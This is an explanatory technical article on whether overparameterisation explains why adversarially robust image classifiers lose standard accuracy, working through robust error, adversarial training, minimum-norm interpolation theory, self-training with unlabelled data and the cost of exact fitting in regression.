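# Overparameterisation as an explanation for conflicts between accuracy and robustness in neural networks

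## What is in conflict, and what does it mean for a network to be overparameterised?

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets them so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The usual test case is an image classifier, which takes a picture and outputs a label such as "horse" or "truck". An attacker who can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice can usually make an ordinary network give the wrong label. Some training methods reduce this weakness, but networks trained with them tend to be somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

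Researchers disagree about why accuracy and robustness can conflict. One explanation is that modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more parameters than their training data can determine. On this view, factors other than the data determine the rest of the network, and may do so poorly.

### Standard error and robust error

Write $f_\theta$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the two quantities in conflict as

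$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

The standard error $L_{\text{std}}$ is the average loss on unmodified test inputs. The robust error $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the average loss after replacing each test input $x$ with the input in an allowed set $T(x)$ that gives the highest loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both are error rates, and standard and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding error.

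In most image work $T(x)$ is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the set of all images whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm, one alternative, measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot if the rest stay the same. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing), with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

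Raghunathan and colleagues require the changes allowed by $T(x)$ to be *consistent*, meaning that the true label has the same distribution at $x'$ as at $x$. An adversarial example is then an input in $T(x)$ that the model gets wrong although its true label has not changed. Without this condition, a network would count as fragile for changing its answer on a picture that now showed something else.

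Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random small change $\delta$ and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, which direction raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection clips any change beyond $\varepsilon$. An attack like this can prove that a network is fragile but not that it is robust, because a better attack might still succeed. Evaluators therefore mostly use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

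At each step of adversarial training, the attack algorithm alters the current batch of training pictures to raise the loss, and the training procedure then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. This minimises an approximation of $L_{\text{rob}}$ that replaces the expectation with an average over the training pictures and the true maximum with the loss the attack reaches. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

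### How large the conflict is

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained the best reported CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, a very deep and wide convolutional network called WideResNet-94-16. Trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, it reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It ranks first on RobustBench, the leaderboard that most of the field uses. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, adds a filter to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a better-adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%. Smaller networks do much worse on both measures. For example, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 81.11% standard and 50.09% robust accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 trained with a well-known method from 2020.

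Papers on robustness rarely report what their networks would have scored without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects this figure for 186 robust models. The best ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5% accuracy, and a plain WideResNet-28-10, much smaller than the record holder, reaches 96.0%. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255 to an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. The robust models trailed by 7.59 points on average, and none beat its match. The average gap was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and only 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. The baselines are published results, not new training runs, and more than half of the CIFAR-10 matches at 8/255 use a related architecture, but the average gap is similar (7.92 points) when only exact matches are counted.

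An ordinary network has essentially no robustness. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks* lists a 100% success rate for AutoAttack against an undefended ResNet, though it is an aggregator page and so a weak source for the exact number. Adversarial training therefore raises robust accuracy by roughly fifty to seventy-five points, while lowering standard accuracy by a few points, or a dozen on small networks.

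The ceiling on robust accuracy is also lower than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled the record network. They classed 727 of these as invalid because the picture now showed some other object or nothing recognisable. At 8/255, the benchmark therefore breaks the consistency condition for roughly 7% of the test set. They estimate that people would average about 90% on the attacked pictures, assuming that people get right everything the network got right. Three human labellers are few, but the team's extrapolation from hundreds of training runs also levelled off at about 90%.

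A simple identity helps in reading all these numbers. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues set it out in 2019 together with a training method, TRADES, that they built on it. A test point adds to the robust error rate in one of two ways. Either the network already gets it wrong, or the network gets it right but some allowed change would carry it across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label switches. Hence

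$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \Pr\big[x \text{ is classified correctly, but some } x' \in T(x) \text{ is not}\big].$$

The last term is the boundary term. For the record network, the standard error is 6.32% and the boundary term is 19.97%. For the plain WideResNet-28-10, they are 4% and, if its robust accuracy is zero, about 96%. TRADES training uses the same split, minimising a loss on clean pictures plus a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack. The user picks the weight, which Bartoldson and colleagues set to 5.

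The identity does not require a trade-off between the two terms. Both are zero for a classifier that gets every point right and keeps its boundary well away from all of them. If such a classifier exists, the observed conflict must have some further cause, and one proposed cause is the number of parameters.

### Parameters, exact fit and capacity

Discussions of overparameterisation often conflate how many parameters a model has, whether it fits the training data exactly, and whether it could represent a robust solution. A toy problem shows how these properties differ.

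Suppose we fit polynomials to training data with ten inputs on a number line. The true function is a staircase, and each input sits in the middle of a flat step. Each training label is the true function's value plus a little random noise. A robust predictor should be flat around each input, so that a small change to the input doesn't change the prediction. As a rough stand-in for robustness, we require only that the polynomial have zero slope at each input.

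| Model | Coefficients | Fits the ten noisy labels exactly? | Contains a function with the true height and zero slope at every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | No | No |
| Degree 9 | 10 | Yes, in exactly one way | No |
| Degree 19 | 20 | Yes, in infinitely many ways | Yes |
| Degree 19, with a penalty on large coefficients | 20 | No | Yes |

A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, and passing through ten points determines all of them, so its slopes at those points can't also be chosen. A polynomial of degree 19 has twenty coefficients, enough to match a chosen height and slope at each point. But fitting only the ten noisy labels doesn't determine the polynomial with the right slopes. It leaves ten degrees of freedom, and most ways of using them give a curve that swings wildly between the points.

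The last row matters most for what follows. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients. With $\Phi$ for the $10 \times 20$ matrix of powers of the inputs, the misfit left over at the optimum is

$$y - \Phi\hat\theta = \lambda\,(\Phi\Phi^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$

which is nonzero for every positive $\lambda$ unless all the labels are zero. The model has twice as many coefficients as data points and still does not pass through the data. So a large model need not fit its training set exactly, and evidence against exact fitting is not automatically evidence against size.

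*Interpolation* is fitting every training label exactly, including noisy ones. *Capacity* is the range of functions a model can represent, and researchers often use width or parameter count as a proxy for it. A model is *overparameterised* if it has enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, define it as having more capacity than the model needs to interpolate the training data. Ordinary image classifiers easily meet that definition, since deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

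Whether a network is overparameterised depends on its training data as well as its size. The smallest network in the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues has 6 million parameters, or 120 for each of the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 training pictures. But they also trained it on 100 million synthetic pictures, which leaves about one parameter for every seventeen pictures. Adversarial training gives the network still more to fit, because it has to fit a whole neighbourhood of each picture. It is therefore less obvious than their size suggests that the record-holding robust networks are overparameterised for the task they actually train on.

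When many settings fit equally well, something other than the data has to choose among them. Theorists mostly study one choice, the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the parameter vector of smallest length among all those that fit exactly:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \{\|\theta\|_2 : X\theta = y\},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. If the only training fact is $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$, then $(2,0)$, $(5,-3)$ and $(1,1)$ all fit, and the minimum-norm choice is $(1,1)$. The choice is less arbitrary than it looks. In linear regression, plain gradient descent started from zero ends up at exactly this solution, although nobody has asked it to keep the parameters small. Such a built-in preference is the implicit bias of a training procedure.

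Two findings contradict the classical statistical view that a model which interpolates noisy data, or fits it exactly, must generalise poorly. In *double descent*, named by Belkin and colleagues, test error rises as a model grows towards the size at which it can just interpolate the training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Gupta and colleagues caution that the curve does not always have this shape, since in deep networks the error often keeps falling with size unless the training labels contain noise. In *benign overfitting*, a model fits noisy training data exactly and still has low standard error, roughly because it absorbs the noise in ways that seldom affect a typical test point. This definition covers only standard error. Attackers do not pick typical points, so a model can overfit benignly and still be highly vulnerable to attack.

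### The claim in two versions

Models can be robust to more than small malicious changes. Robustness to one type of perturbation does not necessarily carry over to another. *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, reports a gap of 23.5 points between norms, averaged over ten robust CIFAR-10 models. A model can also have a low average error but a high worst-group error, which is the error on whichever predefined subgroup of the data it handles worst. And it can do well on test data from the same distribution as its training data but fail when the distribution shifts, for example to pictures from another hospital or season. People have also blamed overparameterisation for these problems.

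There are two versions of the claim that overparameterisation makes accuracy conflict with adversarial robustness, and one concerns finite data. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy in robust training "stems from overparameterization": the training set, even with its perturbed copies, does not determine all the parameters, and the rule that sets the rest can do more harm with robust training than without it. They offer this against two older explanations. In the first, no classifier is both accurate and robust on the problem. In the second, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits to Nakkiran, such a classifier exists but the model class is too simple to contain it. Nakkiran's explanation is therefore too little capacity, which is nearly the opposite of overparameterisation. The explanations also lead to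 different predictions for larger training sets. The loss should shrink if it comes from parameters that finite data leave undetermined, but more data will not remove it if no accurate and robust classifier exists or the model cannot represent one.

The other version is that larger models are less robust than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues describe a large parameter space as one of the main suspected causes of adversarial vulnerability, and find the published evidence contradictory. In their own experiments, the larger networks were more robust.

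Neither version implies the other, though they are easy to confuse. The finite-data version compares two ways of training the same network, while the size version compares networks of different sizes trained in the same way. A wide network could lose several points of standard accuracy to adversarial training and still be more robust than a narrow one. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the cause is size, one should use smaller networks. If the cause is that many solutions fit the data, then more data, or a better rule for choosing among those solutions, would help at any size. If the cause is exact fitting of noisy labels, a penalty like the one in the polynomial example could resolve the conflict without removing any parameters.

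## How can robust training cost accuracy when a classifier with both exists?

The finite-data version of the overparameterisation claim assumes that some classifier is both accurate and robust. Otherwise the conflict would come from the task itself, as in a model by Tsipras and colleagues where no classifier is both. Raghunathan and colleagues use people as evidence for this assumption. Attackers keep their changes too small for a person to notice, so someone who labels the original picture correctly should also label the altered one correctly.

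At a radius of 8/255 this is only roughly true, because some attacks of that size change what a picture shows. Even so, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy to be well above that of the best network.

### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training and test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 0.031.

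| Data set | Usual radius $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two data sets leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. An attacker can make two pictures identical only if they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. On CIFAR-10, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.062, and the closest pair from different classes is more than three times that far apart.

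If all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, some classifier makes no mistakes even under attack at radius $r$. Yang and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input lies at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from the rest, so the label stays the same. The rule is also smooth, because it scores each class by its distance from the input divided by $r$, and this score has a Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input) of at most $1/r$.

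The measurements cover tens of thousands of pictures, so they do not prove that such a classifier exists for all pictures of cats and trucks. Unseen pictures from different classes could lie closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that close pairs must be rare if none turned up in the test sets. Separation in pixel space also does not guarantee that an attacked picture keeps its meaning, since it can become unrecognisable without coming near any picture of another class.

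A classifier that is both accurate and robust can also exist and still be hard to learn. The nearest-class rule needs the distance to every possible picture in a class, but only the training pictures are available. A test picture of a cat lies at least 0.22 from every training picture of another class, but it may lie even further from every training picture of a cat. The rule would then misclassify it if it used only the training pictures.

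Yang and colleagues showed that ordinary architectures have enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on these data sets. They used robust methods to train networks on the test pictures as well as the training pictures, which would invalidate an experiment measuring performance on new pictures. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy. This counts against the explanation that the model class is too simple.

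When the test pictures were left out of adversarial training, the same kind of network did well on the training pictures, even under attack, but much worse on new ones. It scored 99.84% on the training pictures and 83.51% on the test pictures. Under attack, it scored about 93% and 43.51%. Without an attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network.

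### Adding correct data can raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how this can happen with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each label is a linear function of the input, $y = x^\top\theta^\star$, with no noise, and the inputs have more coordinates than there are training points. With squared loss the standard error is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^\star)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta^\star), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

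The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much inputs vary in each direction. A mistake in $\theta$ increases prediction error more in directions where inputs vary a lot.

The analysis compares two minimum-norm interpolants. The *standard* interpolant $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ is the shortest parameter vector that fits the training points. The *augmented* interpolant $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ is the shortest one that fits both the training points and some extra points. In robust training, the extra points are perturbed copies of the training inputs, with correct labels. The true vector $\theta^\star$ fits all of these points and has zero standard and robust error, so if adding the extra points increases error, neither noisy labels nor a lack of capacity can be the cause.

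A minimum-norm interpolant matches $\theta^\star$ in all directions that its training inputs span and is zero in the others. Its mistake is therefore the part of $\theta^\star$ outside that span. Extra points enlarge the span. Take the part of $\theta^\star$ that the standard interpolant misses, and split it into $v$, which the extra points reveal, and $w$, which remains hidden. These two vectors are at right angles. The standard interpolant misses $v + w$ and the augmented one misses only $w$, so

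$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = (v+w)^\top\Sigma(v+w) - w^\top\Sigma w = v^\top\Sigma v + 2w^\top\Sigma v.$$

This is their Theorem 1. The gain term $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The cross term can have either sign, because $w^\top\Sigma v$ is the average over inputs of $(x^\top w)(x^\top v)$. When this average is negative, the mistakes due to $v$ and $w$ tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Learning $v$ then removes a mistake that was offsetting part of the mistake due to $w$. If the cross term outweighs the gain, the standard error rises, even though the augmented vector is closer to $\theta^\star$ in Euclidean distance.

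Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions under which extra data cannot hurt:

- $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. Inputs then vary equally in every direction, and the cross term is $2w^\top v$, which is zero because $v$ and $w$ are at right angles.
- The training points and extra points together span the whole space. Nothing stays hidden, so $w = 0$.
- There is one extra point, and the new direction it adds is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying by $\Sigma$ only stretches it. Then $\Sigma v$ points the same way as $v$, and the cross term is again zero. (Their main text puts this condition on the extra point itself, but the proof needs it for the part of the point outside the span of the training inputs.)

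### A worked example

Their smallest example has three parameters. Let $\theta^\star = (1, 0, 1)$, and let the only training point be $e_3 = (0,0,1)$, whose label is 1. The standard interpolant is $(0,0,1)$. It matches $\theta^\star$ in the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero because the training point gives no information about them.

We now add the point $e_1 + e_2 = (1,1,0)$. Its correct label is also 1, so we can treat it as a change to $e_3$ that preserves the label. The standard interpolant predicts 0 there, so it is not robust to this change. The augmented interpolant must also satisfy $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, and the shortest vector that fits both points is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$.

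Suppose the input coordinates have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The standard interpolant is wrong only in the first coordinate, where it has 0 instead of 1, so its standard error is $1 \times 1^2 = 1$. The augmented interpolant is off by a half in both coordinates, so its standard error is $1 \times \tfrac14 + 10 \times \tfrac14 = 2.75$. In the theorem's terms, $v = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $w = (\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The gain term is 2.75 and the cross term is $-4.5$, so augmentation raises the standard error by 1.75.

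| Points fitted | First two parameters | Standard error, variances 1 and 10 | Standard error, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_3$ | $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $e_3$ and $e_1+e_2$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| $e_3$, $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

The new label implies that the first two parameters sum to 1. Their true values are 1 and 0, but the minimum-norm rule sets both to 1/2. This introduces an error in the second parameter, which the standard interpolant had right by luck, and a mistake there adds ten times as much to the error as an equal mistake in the first. If the variances were equal, the same extra point would halve the error. For this $\theta^\star$, the point increases the error exactly when the second variance is more than three times the first.

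Adding another correctly labelled point, $e_1 - e_2$, removes the harm in both cases. The three points span the space, so they determine all three parameters and the error falls to zero.

### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues also give a visual example using cubic splines, which are curves built from cubic pieces. The fitting rule picks the least curved spline that passes through the data. The true function is a staircase that rises by one at each whole number. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the few others lie slightly to the right of a whole number, on the same step. The attacker can move an input between a whole number and its shifted neighbour without changing the true function's value.

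The staircase coincides with a straight line at the whole numbers. Standard training fits that line, which is correct on almost every input, including steps higher than any in the training data. Robust training adds the shifted neighbours of the training points, so the curve has to flatten out at each step in the training data. After the last training point, the least curved way to continue is to stay flat, so the robust fit misses all the higher steps.

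Here the local shape of each step corresponds to the first coordinate in the worked example, and the overall slope corresponds to the second. A mistake in the slope adds a lot of error because it affects many inputs. In one version, where the training data usually cover only the lower half of the stairs, the ratio of the augmented fit's standard error to the standard fit's grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that error can increase a lot only if the true function is more complex than the standard fit, as a staircase is more complex than a line.

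### Does the gap shrink as the data grow?

If accuracy drops because the training data leave some parameters undetermined, the drop should shrink with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with training sets from one fortieth of the data to all of it, averaging two runs at each size. The gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. With all the data, standard accuracy was 94.63% for ordinary training, 94.15% for adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, and 92.69% at 2/255.

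These radii are much smaller than the usual 8/255. The team used a small network, WideResNet-40-2, to save computation, and it could fit attacked training pictures only at small radii. So the experiment supports the prediction where the conflict is mild, but does not test it at the radius where the conflict is largest. It also shows that a network that easily fits unmodified pictures can lack the capacity to fit attacked ones at larger radii.

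*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple classification problem to show that a larger radius can change the effect of more data. In a version with one input coordinate, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier has a single weight $w$, restricted to between $-W$ and $W$, and its loss is $-ywx$.

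Ordinary training maximises $wm$, where $m$ is the average of $yx$ over the $n$ training examples. It therefore sets $w$ to $W$ if $m$ is positive and to $-W$ if $m$ is negative. Robust training maximises $wm - \varepsilon|w|$, because the attacker can lower every score by $\varepsilon|w|$, so it sets $w$ to zero unless $|m| > \varepsilon$.

With very few examples, $m$ is so noisy that both methods are close to guessing. With somewhat more, ordinary training usually gets the sign right, but $m$ still often falls short of $\varepsilon$, and robust training then ignores the input, so the gap between the two methods widens. If $\varepsilon < \mu$, then $m$ eventually settles above $\varepsilon$, the methods agree, and the gap closes. The closer $\varepsilon$ is to $\mu$, the more examples this takes. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the formula in the paper implies that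 the gap is still widening at 18 examples. If $\varepsilon > \mu$, the attacker can erase the signal, and the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit.

A companion paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), examines the robust classifier's own loss on unmodified inputs rather than the gap. It reports that more data always lowers this loss when $\varepsilon$ is small and eventually raises it when $\varepsilon$ is at least $\mu$, and that when $\varepsilon$ is slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added.

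This middle pattern is doubtful because it does not follow from the training rule that Min and colleagues define. When $\varepsilon < \mu$, a larger $n$ makes $m$ more likely to exceed $\varepsilon$ and less likely to fall below $-\varepsilon$, so the loss should fall steadily. The rise appears if robust training gives $w$ the opposite sign to $m$, instead of setting it to zero, whenever $m$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The gap widens and closes under either rule. Min and colleagues also remark that attacks in practice rarely exceed the signal, which is the case where more data does lasting harm.

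The model in the one-weight example is not overparameterised when it is trained on many examples, yet robust training still lowers its accuracy. For $\varepsilon < \mu$, this drop disappears with unlimited data. The shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence that the cause has to do with finite data, but it does not show that the cause is overparameterisation, because noisy estimates of a few parameters can produce the same curve.

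### Unlabelled and generated pictures

The augmented interpolant goes wrong because it ignores $\Sigma$, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues use this to justify robust self-training, which three groups, one of them including Raghunathan, Duchi and Liang, had proposed in 2019 to improve robust accuracy. In this method, an ordinary network trained on the labelled pictures labels a large set of unlabelled ones, and a new network is then trained robustly on both sets.

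In the linear problem with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this procedure chooses from the parameter vectors that fit the training labels and give the same prediction before and after any allowed change to the input. It picks the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the standard interpolant's. Theorem 2 in the paper guarantees that the chosen vector's standard error is no higher than the standard interpolant's, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

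In the worked example, if the attacker can make only the one change, robust self-training minimises $\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. The solution is $(\tfrac{10}{11}, \tfrac{1}{11})$, with a standard error of $\tfrac{1}{11}$, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard interpolant and 2.75 for the augmented one. Only the rule for choosing among solutions has changed, as the model still has three parameters and the same two labelled points.

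Raghunathan and colleagues then tried the method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images from the larger Tiny Images dataset.

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
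| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra unlabelled pictures, both standard and robust accuracy rose for both robust methods. The gap in standard accuracy between adversarial training and an ordinary network fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. Compared more fairly, with an ordinary network that also had the unlabelled pictures, the gap is 4.6 points, so the extra pictures removed somewhat less than half of it. The robust accuracy figures come from a projected gradient attack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

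Another row of the results suggests that the extra pictures were not enough by themselves. A method that used them only to make predictions stable under attack, without pulling those predictions towards an ordinary network's labels, reached 83.2% standard accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy. The linear theory would predict this, since stability alone does not stop the fit from going wrong in the directions where errors most reduce standard accuracy.

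The conflict also depended on the kind of change. At a radius of 2/255, robust self-training reached 95.15% standard accuracy, slightly above the 94.63% of an ordinary network trained without the extra pictures. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training alone raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it further to 95.8%.

Other theory also supports using unlabelled data. Checking whether a prediction stays stable under attack requires no labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses this fact to prove, for a simple model, that with enough unlabelled data a robust classifier needs no more labelled examples than an ordinary one. An early paper by Raghunathan's team, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), likewise claimed that mitigating the conflict required only unlabelled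 data, though possibly in large amounts. In 2020 the team left open whether any amount could eliminate the conflict.

These results are from 2019 and 2020, and later work has found limits as well as gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports 90.93% standard and 58.41% robust accuracy with the same kind of 500,000-picture set, and finds that gains peak at an intermediate number of extra pictures. As one draws more pictures from the larger collection, a smaller share of them show anything from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Extra inputs help estimate $\Sigma$ only if they come from roughly the right distribution.

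Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe training on such pictures as the state of the art, and use between 1 and 50 million of them for CIFAR-10. The standard method trains the generator only on CIFAR-10's original 50,000 training pictures, so its output adds no new observations, yet it makes classifiers more robust. This suggests that the original pictures contain useful information that plain adversarial training fails to extract, though the generator's built-in biases may supply part of the benefit.

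Synthetic data have not closed the gap. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues was trained on 6,000 synthetic pictures for every real picture in the training set, and it is still less accurate on unmodified pictures than a much smaller network with ordinary training. If finite data were the only cause of the conflict, this much extra data should have reduced it further, unless synthetic pictures are a poor substitute for real ones. Some of the remaining gap may come from attacks that change what a picture shows, since at 8/255 they force the network to learn some wrong labels.

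### From linear regression to deep networks

The theorem holds for any fixed set of features, including spline features. A deep network, however, learns its features during training, and adversarial training changes them. Networks trained with and without it therefore do not share a single $\Sigma$, and the missing information does not divide cleanly into $v$ and $w$. The theorem can explain how correct extra data could do harm, but we cannot use it to calculate whether a given network will lose accuracy, or how much.

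The Euclidean norm is a less serious restriction. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a similar example for interpolants that minimise the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, in which the harm from extra data grows with the number of dimensions. Any fixed preference that ignores how inputs vary could presumably cause the same problem. The assumption of an exact fit is also fairly realistic for networks trained only on the real CIFAR-10 pictures, which reach about 93% accuracy even on attacked training pictures. It is harder to defend for networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated pictures.

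Some experiments suggest that the choice among solutions matters in deep networks. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step and leaves the number of parameters unchanged. With TRADES on SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the standard accuracy of plain adversarial training but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. Each figure comes from a single run. Huang and colleagues improved both accuracies without changing the classifier's architecture, by pushing its internal representation of each attacked picture towards a diffusion model's representation of the same picture.

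A smaller network would not necessarily do better. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in their linear problem to a mismatch between the norm that training minimises and the way inputs vary. Undetermined parameters allow this mismatch to affect accuracy, but deleting parameters is a risky way to fix the problem. If we delete the second coordinate from the worked example, the two labelled points determine the two remaining parameters, and the standard error is zero. If we delete the first coordinate instead, the fit is again unique, but it has $\theta_2 = 1$ and a standard error of 11.

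## Does fitting the training data exactly cost robustness?

Every label in the linear problem of Raghunathan and colleagues was correct, but real training sets contain wrong labels and measurement errors, and a model that interpolates has to reproduce them. Suppose a training picture of a cat is labelled "dog". A network that fits it exactly will output "dog" for that picture and probably for a small region of very similar pictures around it. Few test pictures fall in this region by chance, so the mistake hardly affects standard accuracy. But if the region lies within the perturbation radius of a test picture of a cat, an attacker can move that picture into the region and make the network output "dog".

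The polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients showed that a large model need not fit its training data exactly, so harm from exact fitting is distinct from harm from size.

### The cost of an exact fit in regression

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate the cost for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The training data are $n$ pairs with

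$$Y_i = f^\star(X_i) + \xi_i.$$

The inputs $X_i$ cover the unit cube in $d$ dimensions fairly evenly, and the noise $\xi_i$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The true function $f^\star$ has smoothness $\beta$. When $\beta$ is at most 1, moving the input by a distance $h$ changes $f^\star$ by at most a constant times $h^\beta$. Larger values of $\beta$ also require $f^\star$ to have smooth derivatives.

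An attacker can move a test input $X$ by up to $r$. The adversarial risk of a fitted function $\hat f$ is its robust error with squared loss:

$$R_r(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le r}\big(\hat f(X') - f^\star(X)\big)^2.$$

Peng and Yang call $\hat f$ *δ-interpolating* if it comes within $\delta$ of every training label, so $\delta = 0$ means an exact fit. An earlier paper of theirs, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), gives the best rate that any method can guarantee when it does not have to interpolate:

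$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term is the price of the attack itself. Within the attacker's reach $f^\star$ can change by about $r^{\min(1,\beta)}$, but the prediction still has to match the value at the original input. The other term is the usual error from estimating $f^\star$ with $n$ noisy points. Both omit constant factors. For δ-interpolating methods, the best rate has a third term:

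$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This is the expected square of the largest noise among the training points inside the attacker's ball, after subtracting the allowed misfit.

No interpolator can avoid this loss of robustness. For example, if the true function is zero everywhere, the fitted value at $X_i$ is within $\delta$ of the noise $\xi_i$. The attacker can move the test input onto the training point in the ball with the largest $|\xi_i|$, where the error is at least $|\xi_i| - \delta$. This argument uses only the fitted values at the training points, so it holds for any model with any number of parameters.

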